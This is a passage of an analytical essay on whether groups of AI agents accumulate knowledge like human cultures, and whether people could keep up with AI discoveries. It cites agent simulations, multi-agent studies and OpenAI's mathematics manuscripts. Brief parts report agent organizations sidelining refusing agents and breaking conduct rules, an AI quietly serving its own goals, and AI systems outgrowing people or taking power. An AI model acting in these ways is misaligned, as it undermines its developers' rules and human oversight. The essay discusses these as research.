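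In their interview, Patel suggested to Henrich that future AI systems might hold the whole internet in context and in effect meet everyone at once, and that to them people would be like "those people isolated in Tasmania". Tasmania was Henrich's own example of what isolation does to a population's tools. Henrich said that he had no strong opinions on the matter and that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he had several worries about what a population of copies would lack.

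### Could developers add variation deliberately?

Henrich's first worry is that AIs would make too few mistakes, since many innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. Patel answered that language models already make plenty of mistakes, and that hallucination is in a sense no different from creativity. Henrich allowed that there might be a way to harness hallucination.

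Developers can produce errors by increasing the randomness in how a model chooses each word, which is already partly random, or by giving each copy different instructions or training data. Finding the rare useful error among the many bad ones is harder. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, does this for computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system keeps a varied set of good versions to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, known since 1969. Deliberate variation can therefore work where a test is quick, accurate and cheap to run, but without such a test, extra randomness mostly produces extra mistakes.

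More randomness may not produce many new ideas, either. According to PRESS.LV's *ИИ начали думать одинаково* ("AIs have begun to think alike"), researchers gave open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and compared 25 of them in detail. Answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. When asked for a metaphor for time, most models chose a river or a weaver. Using models from several companies therefore adds less variety than one might expect, perhaps because the companies train on similar text in similar ways. The models named in the report are no longer new, and a metaphor is a poor test of scientific imagination. But if separately built models are this alike, copies of a single model probably need more than different random seeds to produce different ideas.

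Weight sharing also conflicts with variety. Each round of averaging makes the copies identical again, and copies that train apart for long enough may no longer average well. A developer who wanted both would probably let groups of copies diverge for a while and have them share results as text, which would preserve variety but lose some of the speed of weight sharing.

Henrich also stressed chance meetings. He cited a study that tracked Silicon Valley employees through mobile-phone data and found that companies whose staff went to the same coffee shops were more likely to cite each other's patents. This seems the easiest of his worries to address. A developer could pair agents at random, or show an agent working on batteries a paper about cell membranes, millions of times a day. But a meeting is useful only if each side knows something the other does not. If every agent had the whole internet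 in context, as Patel imagines, they would have little to tell each other except what they had just discovered. Agents with different specialities would gain more from meeting.

Another worry is that AI systems that learn from each other in isolation would miss real shocks. Wars, pandemics, bad harvests and economic crises force people to change what they do, and Henrich says they bring new information into the system. A developer can simulate a crisis, but the simulation will contain only the surprises that a person or program put into it. The worry applies less to AI systems at work in the economy, which would face the same shocks as everyone else.

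Henrich was also wary of Patel's plan to copy successful firms exactly, because a practice that works now may fail a decade later, once conditions have changed. As a remedy, he suggested keeping "lots of different variants". A digital firm could store old versions cheaply and revive one when it became useful again, which human organisations can rarely do.

Henrich's hardest example to answer is about institutions. He argues that one branch of Christianity turned European families into small monogamous households, with large effects on how those societies worked. He doubts that an AI would have thought of this. It arose through cultural evolution, without anyone planning the result, because societies organised this way turned out differently over centuries. Patel replied that AI firms could try a wider range of cultures and copy the good ones more faithfully. That would help with office rules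 whose effects show up within weeks, but if a rule's effects take a generation to appear, even a million copies would have to wait to see them, unless they could predict the result.

On the whole, Henrich's worries look more like engineering problems than permanent limits. Developers can add variation, but they need to know it is missing, pay for it, and be able to recognise the useful results.

### What sharing does not speed up

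That last requirement depends on the world outside the computers. Patel accepts this in his essay, saying that a firm's internal planning needs an outer "loss function", an independent measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss. Market feedback is slow, but it is harder to distort than the firm's own forecasts, and a very large firm that relied on those forecasts could drift away from what customers want. Copying the planners would not help, because every copy would miss the same things.

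The agents in *Learning on the Job* had the same dependence on a smaller scale, because their memory was built from verdicts and corrections. In programming, a test can often give a verdict in seconds. In medicine, a verdict may take months, as it did in Moderna's large vaccine trial, and a thousand copies could not have shortened the wait for infections.

Researchers can sometimes get feedback faster, but doing so takes extra work or equipment. A good simulation can replace some experiments, though somebody has to check it against real ones first. Laboratories can also run more experiments at once. Suppose a problem takes ten month-long experiments in a row, each with two possible results that determine what to try next. One team would need ten months and ten experiments. A large population of AI researchers could plan for every possible sequence of results and finish in a month, but they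 would need 1,023 experiments and the laboratories to run them. With twenty steps, they would need more than a million experiments. If each experiment requires something the previous one made, such as a new strain of wheat, researchers can't run them all at once, however many laboratories are available.

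## Do groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge now?

Agents that keep records of their attempts already get better at their work, but cumulative culture requires more. A group of AI agents would have cumulative culture if later agents built on what earlier ones left behind and reached results that a single agent with the same amount of computation would not. Agents may also coordinate, by agreeing on a choice or dividing up a job, or imitate one another, which can look impressive even if their shared knowledge doesn't grow.

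### Why the comparison needs equal computation

A group of five agents gets five attempts at a problem, which helps even if the agents never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five agents answered questions and then debated their answers. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, the most common of the five answers before debate 74.7 percent, and the group's answer after debate 71.5 percent. The group beat the single attempt only because it made more attempts, and the debate lowered its accuracy.

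Across the nine studies in the same audit, groups were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model that could make several attempts or had a comparable budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did as well as groups or better on questions that take several steps, when both could think for equally long. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that groups did better on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With comparable computation, debate scored 1.3 points higher than independent attempts, and a system in which models combine one another's answers scored 2.7 points higher. The effects are small in both directions, so the result probably depends on the task and the model.

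There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion in these tests. If every agent starts with the same information, talking cannot add any, though it may help them use what they have. Agents should gain more when each knows something different, provided they pass that information on and combine it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with one open-weight model on a task that splits the evidence among the agents. The debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

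These studies cover one question at a time, so knowledge has no time to accumulate. Researchers can only see whether it grows in a population that outlasts its members.

### TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes such a population, built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid scattered with food. Each agent is an instance of a fairly small DeepSeek model and starts with 50 units of energy. It loses one unit at every step and regains some by eating. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits its personality with small random changes. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps, thirty times the maximum lifespan.

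The agents can remember very little. In the standard version, an agent sees only its current immediate surroundings, its own last action, and a note to itself of about 150 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which the software cuts off at 250. It can message agents within sight and leave a written text, called an artifact, on a square. Agents that reach the square can read, change, take or destroy the artifact, which can outlast its author indefinitely. Since the model's weights never change, artifacts are the population's only durable memory.

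The researchers later used two of Anthropic's Claude models to read the records. For each text, a model judged which earlier texts its author had reused, altered or directly referred to. These links formed a family tree of texts, and the researchers used its longest line of descent to measure accumulation. In one line, agents merged scattered advice into a survival guide and later expanded it. In another, an agent left markers to find its own way around, and other agents later used them to find food.

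The researchers varied the conditions and ran each version five times. The table gives averages for five of the eight versions.

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Texts per agent | Longest line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| No encouragement beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
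| Agents cannot read texts once written | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |

The last row is the best evidence that agents build on each other's texts. When agents could not read the texts, the longest line was less than a third as long as in the standard version, even though these populations lasted longer. But a line of 51 texts is still surprisingly long for agents that could not read any of them. The agents may have heard about earlier texts in messages or remembered their own, or the Claude models may have found connections that were not there. Some of the 175 links in the standard version could have the same explanations.

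Several versions failed because the population died out. When the instructions urged agents to be creative, they wrote 9.6 texts each but neglected to eat and reproduce, and the population lasted only 108 steps on average, barely more than one lifetime. Populations whose agents could see the last 20 steps also died out early, even with plentiful food, and the researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded the agents. They conclude that culture grows better when agents store their memories in the world than when they hold more in mind. The table supports this only in part. Dividing the second column by the fourth shows that the line of descent grew by about one text every four steps in both versions with the longer view, compared with one every ten in the standard version. The agents with the longer view seem to have built on each other's work quickly enough but died out too soon.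 Populations also died out early when writing each text used up ten units of energy, and their texts were about as simple as those of agents that could not read.

Other results suggest that the texts were of little use. Most scored zero for novelty, and in the standard version only about one in 250 scored in the medium or high range. More importantly, although the written culture in TerraLingua brought more cooperation and less aggression, the populations that lasted longest were the ones that could not read, perhaps because reading took up attention that agents needed for finding food. The Polar Inuit, by contrast, declined when they lost the kayak.

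The texts also included rules for sharing energy, a "collaboration wiki", and manifestos for and against central command. These resemble human institutions, but the model was trained on text about such institutions, and a single instance could probably have written any of these texts at the first attempt. So the study shows that later agents built on the work of earlier ones, but not that they produced anything a single agent couldn't. All versions of the study compare one population with another, so none tests a single agent given the same amount of computation.

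An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes had a clearer measure of success. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes it, agents played a game about giving to one another for ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation and payoffs rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o. The rise looks like accumulation, but the design cannot rule out that Claude tended to write more generous strategies whenever it wrote a new one. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of the languages that agents develop among themselves, concludes that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture. That is a reasonable summary of these simulations too, though having the ingredients does not mean the agents have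 produced cumulative culture.

### Learning from others on an equal budget

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) makes the comparison that TerraLingua lacks. It compares agents that could watch each other with the same number of agents working alone, when both groups use the same total number of tokens across all agents. Both groups search in parallel, so the social group can do better only if the exchange itself is useful.

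In the first experiment, ten agents played a game in which each chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, unknown to the agents at the start. In every round, an agent could first see what another agent had just chosen and earned, but deciding whom to watch used tokens it needed for its own choice. A simple program with a sensible rule for when to copy earned clearly more than the same program working alone, so watching others was worthwhile. None of the three language models reliably benefited. With equal token use, two did slightly better with others to watch and one did worse, but no difference was statistically clear.

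Once a few agents had found good options, the others settled on them and stopped looking for better ones. The models did not fail by copying bad choices. In 93 percent of cases, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than the best it had found by itself. Some agents also spent so long considering whom to copy that they ran out of tokens before choosing. Qwen3-14B made a valid choice in 98 percent of rounds when alone and 81 percent when it could watch others. Neither reserving tokens for the choice nor forcing agents to explore put the social groups ahead.

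In a second experiment, which came closer to real work, agents wrote and revised "skill files", written procedures that an agent reads before it does a task, and could copy each other's. When agents could see others' files, the model GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 1.3 percentage points higher accuracy over the course of learning, and GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens to learn. At equal cost, however, neither model did clearly better than agents working alone. Agents copied files, revised them and passed them on, as cumulative culture requires, but by the end most files descended from only one or two of the population's first revisions.

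In Henrich's formula, β ln *N* − α, a population like this has a much smaller *N* than its number of agents suggests. The agents copied skill files exactly, so the loss in copying was small, but they kept too little variety to benefit from it. These were small or mid-sized models not trained in when to copy, and the simple program shows that a better policy exists. Developers could probably train models to follow one, so the result describes present agents rather than a permanent limit.

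### Copying in the wild

Researchers had built the settings for these experiments. In June 2026, many agents met on a few small German wikis that nobody had designed for them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses what they left there. The agents were taking timed tests that OpenAI was running. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate, they used the wikis to leave questions and answers for other agents on the same test. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards.

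The study followed 1,201 usernames through their choice of page, name and wording. In all three, an agent took an option about as often as that option appeared in what it could see. If a page filled a fifth of the list of recent edits, a newcomer chose it about a fifth of the time. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. For wording, the researchers write the probability that an agent uses form A instead of form B as

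P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of A among the uses already on the page. The numbers μ_A and μ_B represent habit, meaning how often an agent uses a form when it sees only the other one. For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, the two add up to about 0.09. If they are 0.05 and 0.04 and 60 percent of the earlier uses are A, a new agent writes A with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.6, or about 60 percent. Habits were stronger for things like capital letters, which the model would have had a preference about anyway.

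Simulations with only this kind of copying and a little innovation reproduced how many agents gathered on each page, how often each part of a name appeared, and how pages came to differ from one another. The simulated agents did not take the quality of a page or word into account, so whoever wrote first had a large influence on everyone who came later.

This is mainly evidence that the agents imitated each other. Imitation was enough to coordinate them, because it gave them a common vocabulary and brought them to the same pages. It is not a sign that they were worse at learning than people. The same kind of model describes how people choose baby names, and people who copy names also improve harpoons, because they notice whether a harpoon works. The study covers pages, names and wording, and does not measure whether later agents chose the better answers or improved on them. The wiki preserved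 answers for agents that arrived after the agents that wrote them had gone, but the agents never organised what they had. At the end, 88 percent of the 3,769 pages in the largest collection had no link from any other page, so much of what the agents wrote was hard for later ones to find.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers its first eight months, during which about 185,000 active agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them and that the site had no way to check whether an account was autonomous. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

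In many respects, the agents' activity on Moltbook looks like that of people. A few posts attract most of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post gets new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another gets only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents respond strongly to social rewards and adopt the norms of the communities they join, which is another form of imitation. Sustained exchange seems to be rarer. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels, and larger discussions had more parallel replies but hardly longer chains. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity may be "largely a thin simulacrum" of human behaviour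 online.

None of this is evidence that agents accumulate knowledge, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. Agents could learn from a post without replying to it, and most human discussion online also adds little to knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to follow a technique from post to post and check whether agents that used the later versions did better at a task.

### Following the majority

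Agents are good at reaching agreement. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), groups of agents chose between equally good options. Each agent could see what the others had chosen and tended to side with the majority. This tendency varies by model and weakens as the group grows, so each model has a critical group size above which agreement does not emerge. For some of the most capable models tested, De Marzo and colleagues put that size at more than a thousand agents, which is larger than the groups in which humans typically reach agreement.

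This is pure coordination, since there was nothing to learn. Agreement is useful when any shared choice will do, as with a file format, but it can do harm when only one answer is right. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to other participants, mostly when the others' answer was close to their own. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. Research reviewed in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Attempts to make them resist wrong majorities generally made them less responsive to correct ones.

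Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives when discussion makes a group less accurate. Suppose that in each round a share *a* of the wrong agents become right and a share *b* of the right agents become wrong. The group then moves towards an accuracy of

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

whatever its starting point. If a round corrects 20 percent of the wrong agents and misleads 10 percent of the right ones, the limit is two-thirds. A group that starts at 50 percent improves, while one that starts at 75 percent falls to 72.5 after one round and keeps falling. Real agents do not change their minds at constant rates, but the formula explains how discussion can help a weak group and hurt a strong one. Accumulation would require a group to recognise the better answer even when few of its members hold it.

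### Organizations and real work

Companies usually set up groups of agents to divide work, and the benefits of that are easier to see. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with single agents on twelve tasks. In ten, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns at a consultancy emailed each other and wrote a business proposal. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among agents that reviewed each other's code. On average, the groups scored higher on business goals than a single agent built on the same model, but they followed the developer's rules of conduct less closely.

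Dividing the work helps explain both results. An agent that sees only its own part of a job can concentrate on it, but may overlook a rule that applies to the whole. Agents that refused to take part in a dubious proposal also had little effect, because the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Refusals may account for some of the organizations' lead on business goals, since an agent working alone writes no useful proposal if it refuses. The researchers gave the single programmer more iterations to allow for the larger job, but this is not the same as equal computation. The study is good evidence of coordination, but it does not test accumulation, because each organization worked on one task and left nothing for a successor.

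Agents now also work in large numbers on problems that matter to their developers. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation. Agents can therefore communicate on a scale that people would struggle to match in so short a time, but these figures don't measure how much the agents learned from each other or what a single agent could have done with the same computation.

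In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise this work. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. If the figures are roughly right, agents now contribute substantially to a field that accumulates knowledge in code, results and records that later agents can use. But people at the company use those records too, and it trains new models, so the increase could come from better models rather than from agents learning from one another. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that AI systems take part in cumulative research than that a group of them could sustain it alone.

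### Evans and Holme on collective AI intelligence

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect groups of AI agents to matter more than any single system. In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization. Language let people build on what others knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things no member understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They think the next leap will come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and that designing good institutions for these agents will matter as much as designing the agents.

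Evans and colleagues draw their main evidence from single models. In a study by some of the same researchers, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 worked through hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view, though nobody had trained them to do so. Strengthening this tendency made them more accurate. Evans and colleagues infer that good reasoning is a social process even within one mind. That may be right, but it weakens the case for groups. If one model can hold the debate by itself, adding more copies may bring little benefit, which would help explain why single agents do so well in comparisons at equal computation.

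The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires the work of Evans, replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He writes that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not simply grow with size. He suggests that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now be roughly in balance, in which case neither people nor the agents trained on their knowledge would get much further. He does not claim to know this, but says nobody has shown otherwise. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with an interest in them; Evans and his co-authors all belong to a research team at Google. Finally, he thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, since commercial pressure may soon make AI systems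 quite unlike it.

The experiments give some support to Holme's doubts. Agents sometimes settle on the first good option or follow a majority away from the right answer, and researchers can measure both forms of collective stupidity. His suggestion of a balance is harder to accept, because no evidence here points to a fixed limit, and small changes in how agents are organised can have large effects. Evans and colleagues note that almost none of the research on human teams has influenced the design of AI reasoning. They want agents with distinct roles and structured disagreement, which might preserve the variety that present groups lose. Holme's warning about analogies applies equally to the Neanderthal comparison, and the remedy in both cases is to measure what agents and people do.

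### The missing comparison

To learn how groups of agents compare with people, researchers would need to test them against a connected group of people who have the same tools. Showing that groups of agents beat single agents would not settle the question. None of the studies above includes such a test against people. Researchers have compared Moltbook's statistics with Reddit's, but the two sites have no common task. The word game study compared all-human chains with all-AI ones, but the people had no AI to help them and the search lasted only ten turns.

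A better experiment would give two groups the same long task, such as improving a piece of software or a design that a test can score. One group would be people with AI agents as tools, and the other would be agents alone. Both would use the same models, have the same budget, and keep a shared archive. The researchers would replace some members of each group at regular intervals, so that knowledge survived only if somebody passed it on. They would also run matching groups whose members could not communicate. The difference in improvement between each connected group and its isolated counterpart would show how much the connected group gained from learning collectively. Comparing the two gains would directly estimate part of the collective learning gap.

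The result would depend on how the researchers set the budget. Agents work much faster than people, so equal time would favour them on tasks that a computer can check. Equal spending would be fairer in some ways, but the result would then depend on wages and the price of computation, which can change a lot within a year. Reporting both would be best. A laboratory task would also give a different result from a software task, because both groups would have to wait for the same experiments.

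## Would people keep access to what AI systems learn?

How far ahead AI systems get depends on how fast they learn and how much of what they learn reaches people. If two populations promptly absorb each other's discoveries, neither can get far ahead, even if one makes nearly all the discoveries. The Neanderthal comparison therefore assumes that people would be both slower to learn than AI systems and cut off from what those systems know.

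Contact with people who know something does not always give access to what they know. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) gives an example from the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861 Aboriginal people gave members of the expedition cakes made from the seeds of a plant called nardoo. The explorers refused further help from people they thought inferior. They gathered and ground the seeds themselves, as they had seen the local people do, but did not notice that the seed cases had to be roasted first. The food satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

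### AI models start from human culture

AI systems start out connected to people, because developers train language models largely on human writing. The political scientist Farrell, the psychologist Gopnik and two co-authors emphasize this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), where they classify these models with writing, print and markets as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the ratings that workers gave the model's answers during training. Like a market price, the answer is useful even though it leaves out most of the detail.

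On this view, people can draw on what AI systems learn as readers draw on a library, so there is no second population for them to fall behind. Some of AI's recent successes in mathematics fit this view. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result from OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

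The library comparison gets weaker as AI systems learn more from their own attempts. AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying matrices by testing many programs, and nobody had written that method down before. Farrell and colleagues also thought larger models of the same kind would not become agents, but developers have since built agents around such models. Even if all of AI's knowledge had come from people, AI systems and people could still diverge, as Tasmanians and other Aboriginal Australians did after the sea separated them.

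### Why discoveries might spread

Levy, a philosopher, expects AI systems to develop cumulative culture and perhaps to become better at it than people. But he thinks people would benefit from the AI systems' innovations, even if the systems were unfriendly. Techniques have often spread between rival groups, and they spread partly through objects, so people can use a better instrument they didn't invent. He also expects the internet to help people copy innovations quickly enough to cope with faster change.

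Levy's historical evidence is less reassuring than it seems, because a group can adopt a rival's techniques and still disappear as a group. He notes that conflicts sometimes ended when one group adopted the other's innovations and was absorbed into it. This may also have happened to some Neanderthals.

Grace argues on economic grounds that AI systems would sell their work instead of hoarding it. Even if its owners kept the proceeds, an AI system might gain a little influence, for instance by writing advertisements that served its own goals as well as the client's. Grace limits this argument to systems moderately more capable than people and accepts that more capable ones might take power in the long run.

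I think the main weakness of this argument is that a company can sell work without sharing the knowledge behind it. A drug company sells pills without explaining how to make them. An AI company can likewise sell answers while keeping the model's weights private, and the large AI companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on those answers. Customers would be better off but might learn little.

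### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leaks

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that innovations leak. He and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating, on a blog they shared, whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools that could improve one another. It planned to keep the tools to itself, enter one industry after another and eventually dominate the economy. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical, because companies depend on outside suppliers and their ideas spread as employees change jobs and rivals study their products. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart's California laboratory, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Its researchers hoped to use their inventions to make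 better ones, but the laboratory never got far ahead of everyone else, and other companies developed its ideas.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the brains of the people using them, so the improvements soon ran out. He thought an AI that improved its own thinking might keep improving and could outgrow everyone else in weeks or even hours, leaving little time for its discoveries to leak. He also doubted that differently built AI systems could easily exchange what they had learned.

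Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about leaks between AI developers. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length, and kept its methods secret. Four months later DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model and described how it had trained them. Distillation also works between models with different structures. But people still did much of the research in those years, so these cases don't show what would happen if an AI improved itself within weeks.

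Secrets can also take a long time to leak. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in England, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to send coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The agency did not disclose this until 1997, but three researchers in the United States had found essentially the same method by 1977. Outsiders can rediscover a secret quickly when they already know almost enough to find it. If AI systems got decades ahead, people would have much less chance of rediscovering what the systems had learned.

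### How far open models lag behind

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, which gives people more lasting access than a chatbot does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

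Other measures show open models lagging further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, finds that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Its data are imperfect, but if the same correction applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be nearly eight months.

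These estimates also leave out the time a company uses a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a company today kept a model to itself for six months and open models took another four months to match it, the public would get an equivalent open model ten months after the company's staff got the original.

Open weights let people use an ability without understanding it, and running a large model requires expensive computers. The lag therefore shows how soon people can get a similar tool, provided developers keep releasing weights, but not how soon they will gain the knowledge it contains.

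### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public GitHub repository. They covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. By one ranking, the solved problems included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

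Anyone can download the manuscripts, but absorbing their results is much harder. If checking one took a mathematician two working weeks, checking them all would take her about thirty years. Mathematicians can divide the work, but only a few specialists may be able to judge a given result. Researchers expect the checking to take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

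Poor writing slows people down when they read AI-written mathematics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes one mathematician who dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, but also another who thought the ones he saw were better at citing other people's work.

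Computers can do part of the checking. About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Mathematicians can rely on such a result before they understand the proof, but they still have to check that the Lean version states the theorem they care about.

People also have to check that a formal proof matches the written argument. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. If so, someone who studies the paper is learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

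Errors are a greater worry where there is no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors.

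AI tools could help people read the manuscripts, but the tools may not be good enough. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". The proof may have been wrong, or the public model may have failed to follow a stronger model's work. Without an expert audit, she could not tell which from the reply.

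People can absorb AI discoveries more easily when they arrive one at a time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a disproof the company's model found in May has already inspired further work. Mathematicians are also adopting AI quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

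Other AI developers can probably use the release fastest, because they can train models on all 722 manuscripts without waiting for people to understand them. The release may therefore narrow the gap between AI systems more than the gap between AI systems and people.

### What companies keep to themselves

OpenAI published the manuscripts but not the prompts or the model that wrote them. It has given no release date for the model, and its summaries of the model's reasoning cover only 10 of the 372 families of results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to disclose which problems the model failed to solve, which would help other researchers see where its methods stop working.

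In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, decided what to do with it. The precaution is sensible after the earlier errors, but nobody outside the committee can learn from the proof in the meantime.

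Commercial secrecy can last longer. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American.

Companies also restrict some abilities for safety. Public models generally refuse to help people make biological weapons, while a company's own testers may use versions that do not refuse. Such restrictions can be worthwhile even when they widen the gap. They used to be easier to get around. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and by August two graduate students had built a similar model with about $50,000 of computing. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, so students could not copy it in the same way.

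The strongest commercial reason for secrecy may be AI research itself. Grace's argument works when a company earns more by selling its AI's labour than by using it. If that labour could produce a much better model, the company might prefer to keep the labour for itself, as UberTool planned to do. The company could still sell older models to pay for the research. Customers would then see steady improvement without knowing how far ahead the company's internal systems were.

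Even published reasoning may be of limited use to people. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. If future agents exchange internal signals or changes to their weights, there may be no readable record to publish. Someone would have to translate what the agents learned into a form people could study, and the translation might lose important details.

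People may also start sharing less of what they know. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told Business Insider that some young researchers fear they contributed to OpenAI's results by using its tools. He thinks they may become less willing to discuss their work in public, Tom's Hardware reports. Buckmaster and a colleague have accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI denies this. Farrell and colleagues describe a more general conflict of interest, in which the owners of a distribution system profit from getting other people's information cheaply. If researchers respond by publishing less, people will also find it harder to learn from one another.

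### A simple model of AI's lead

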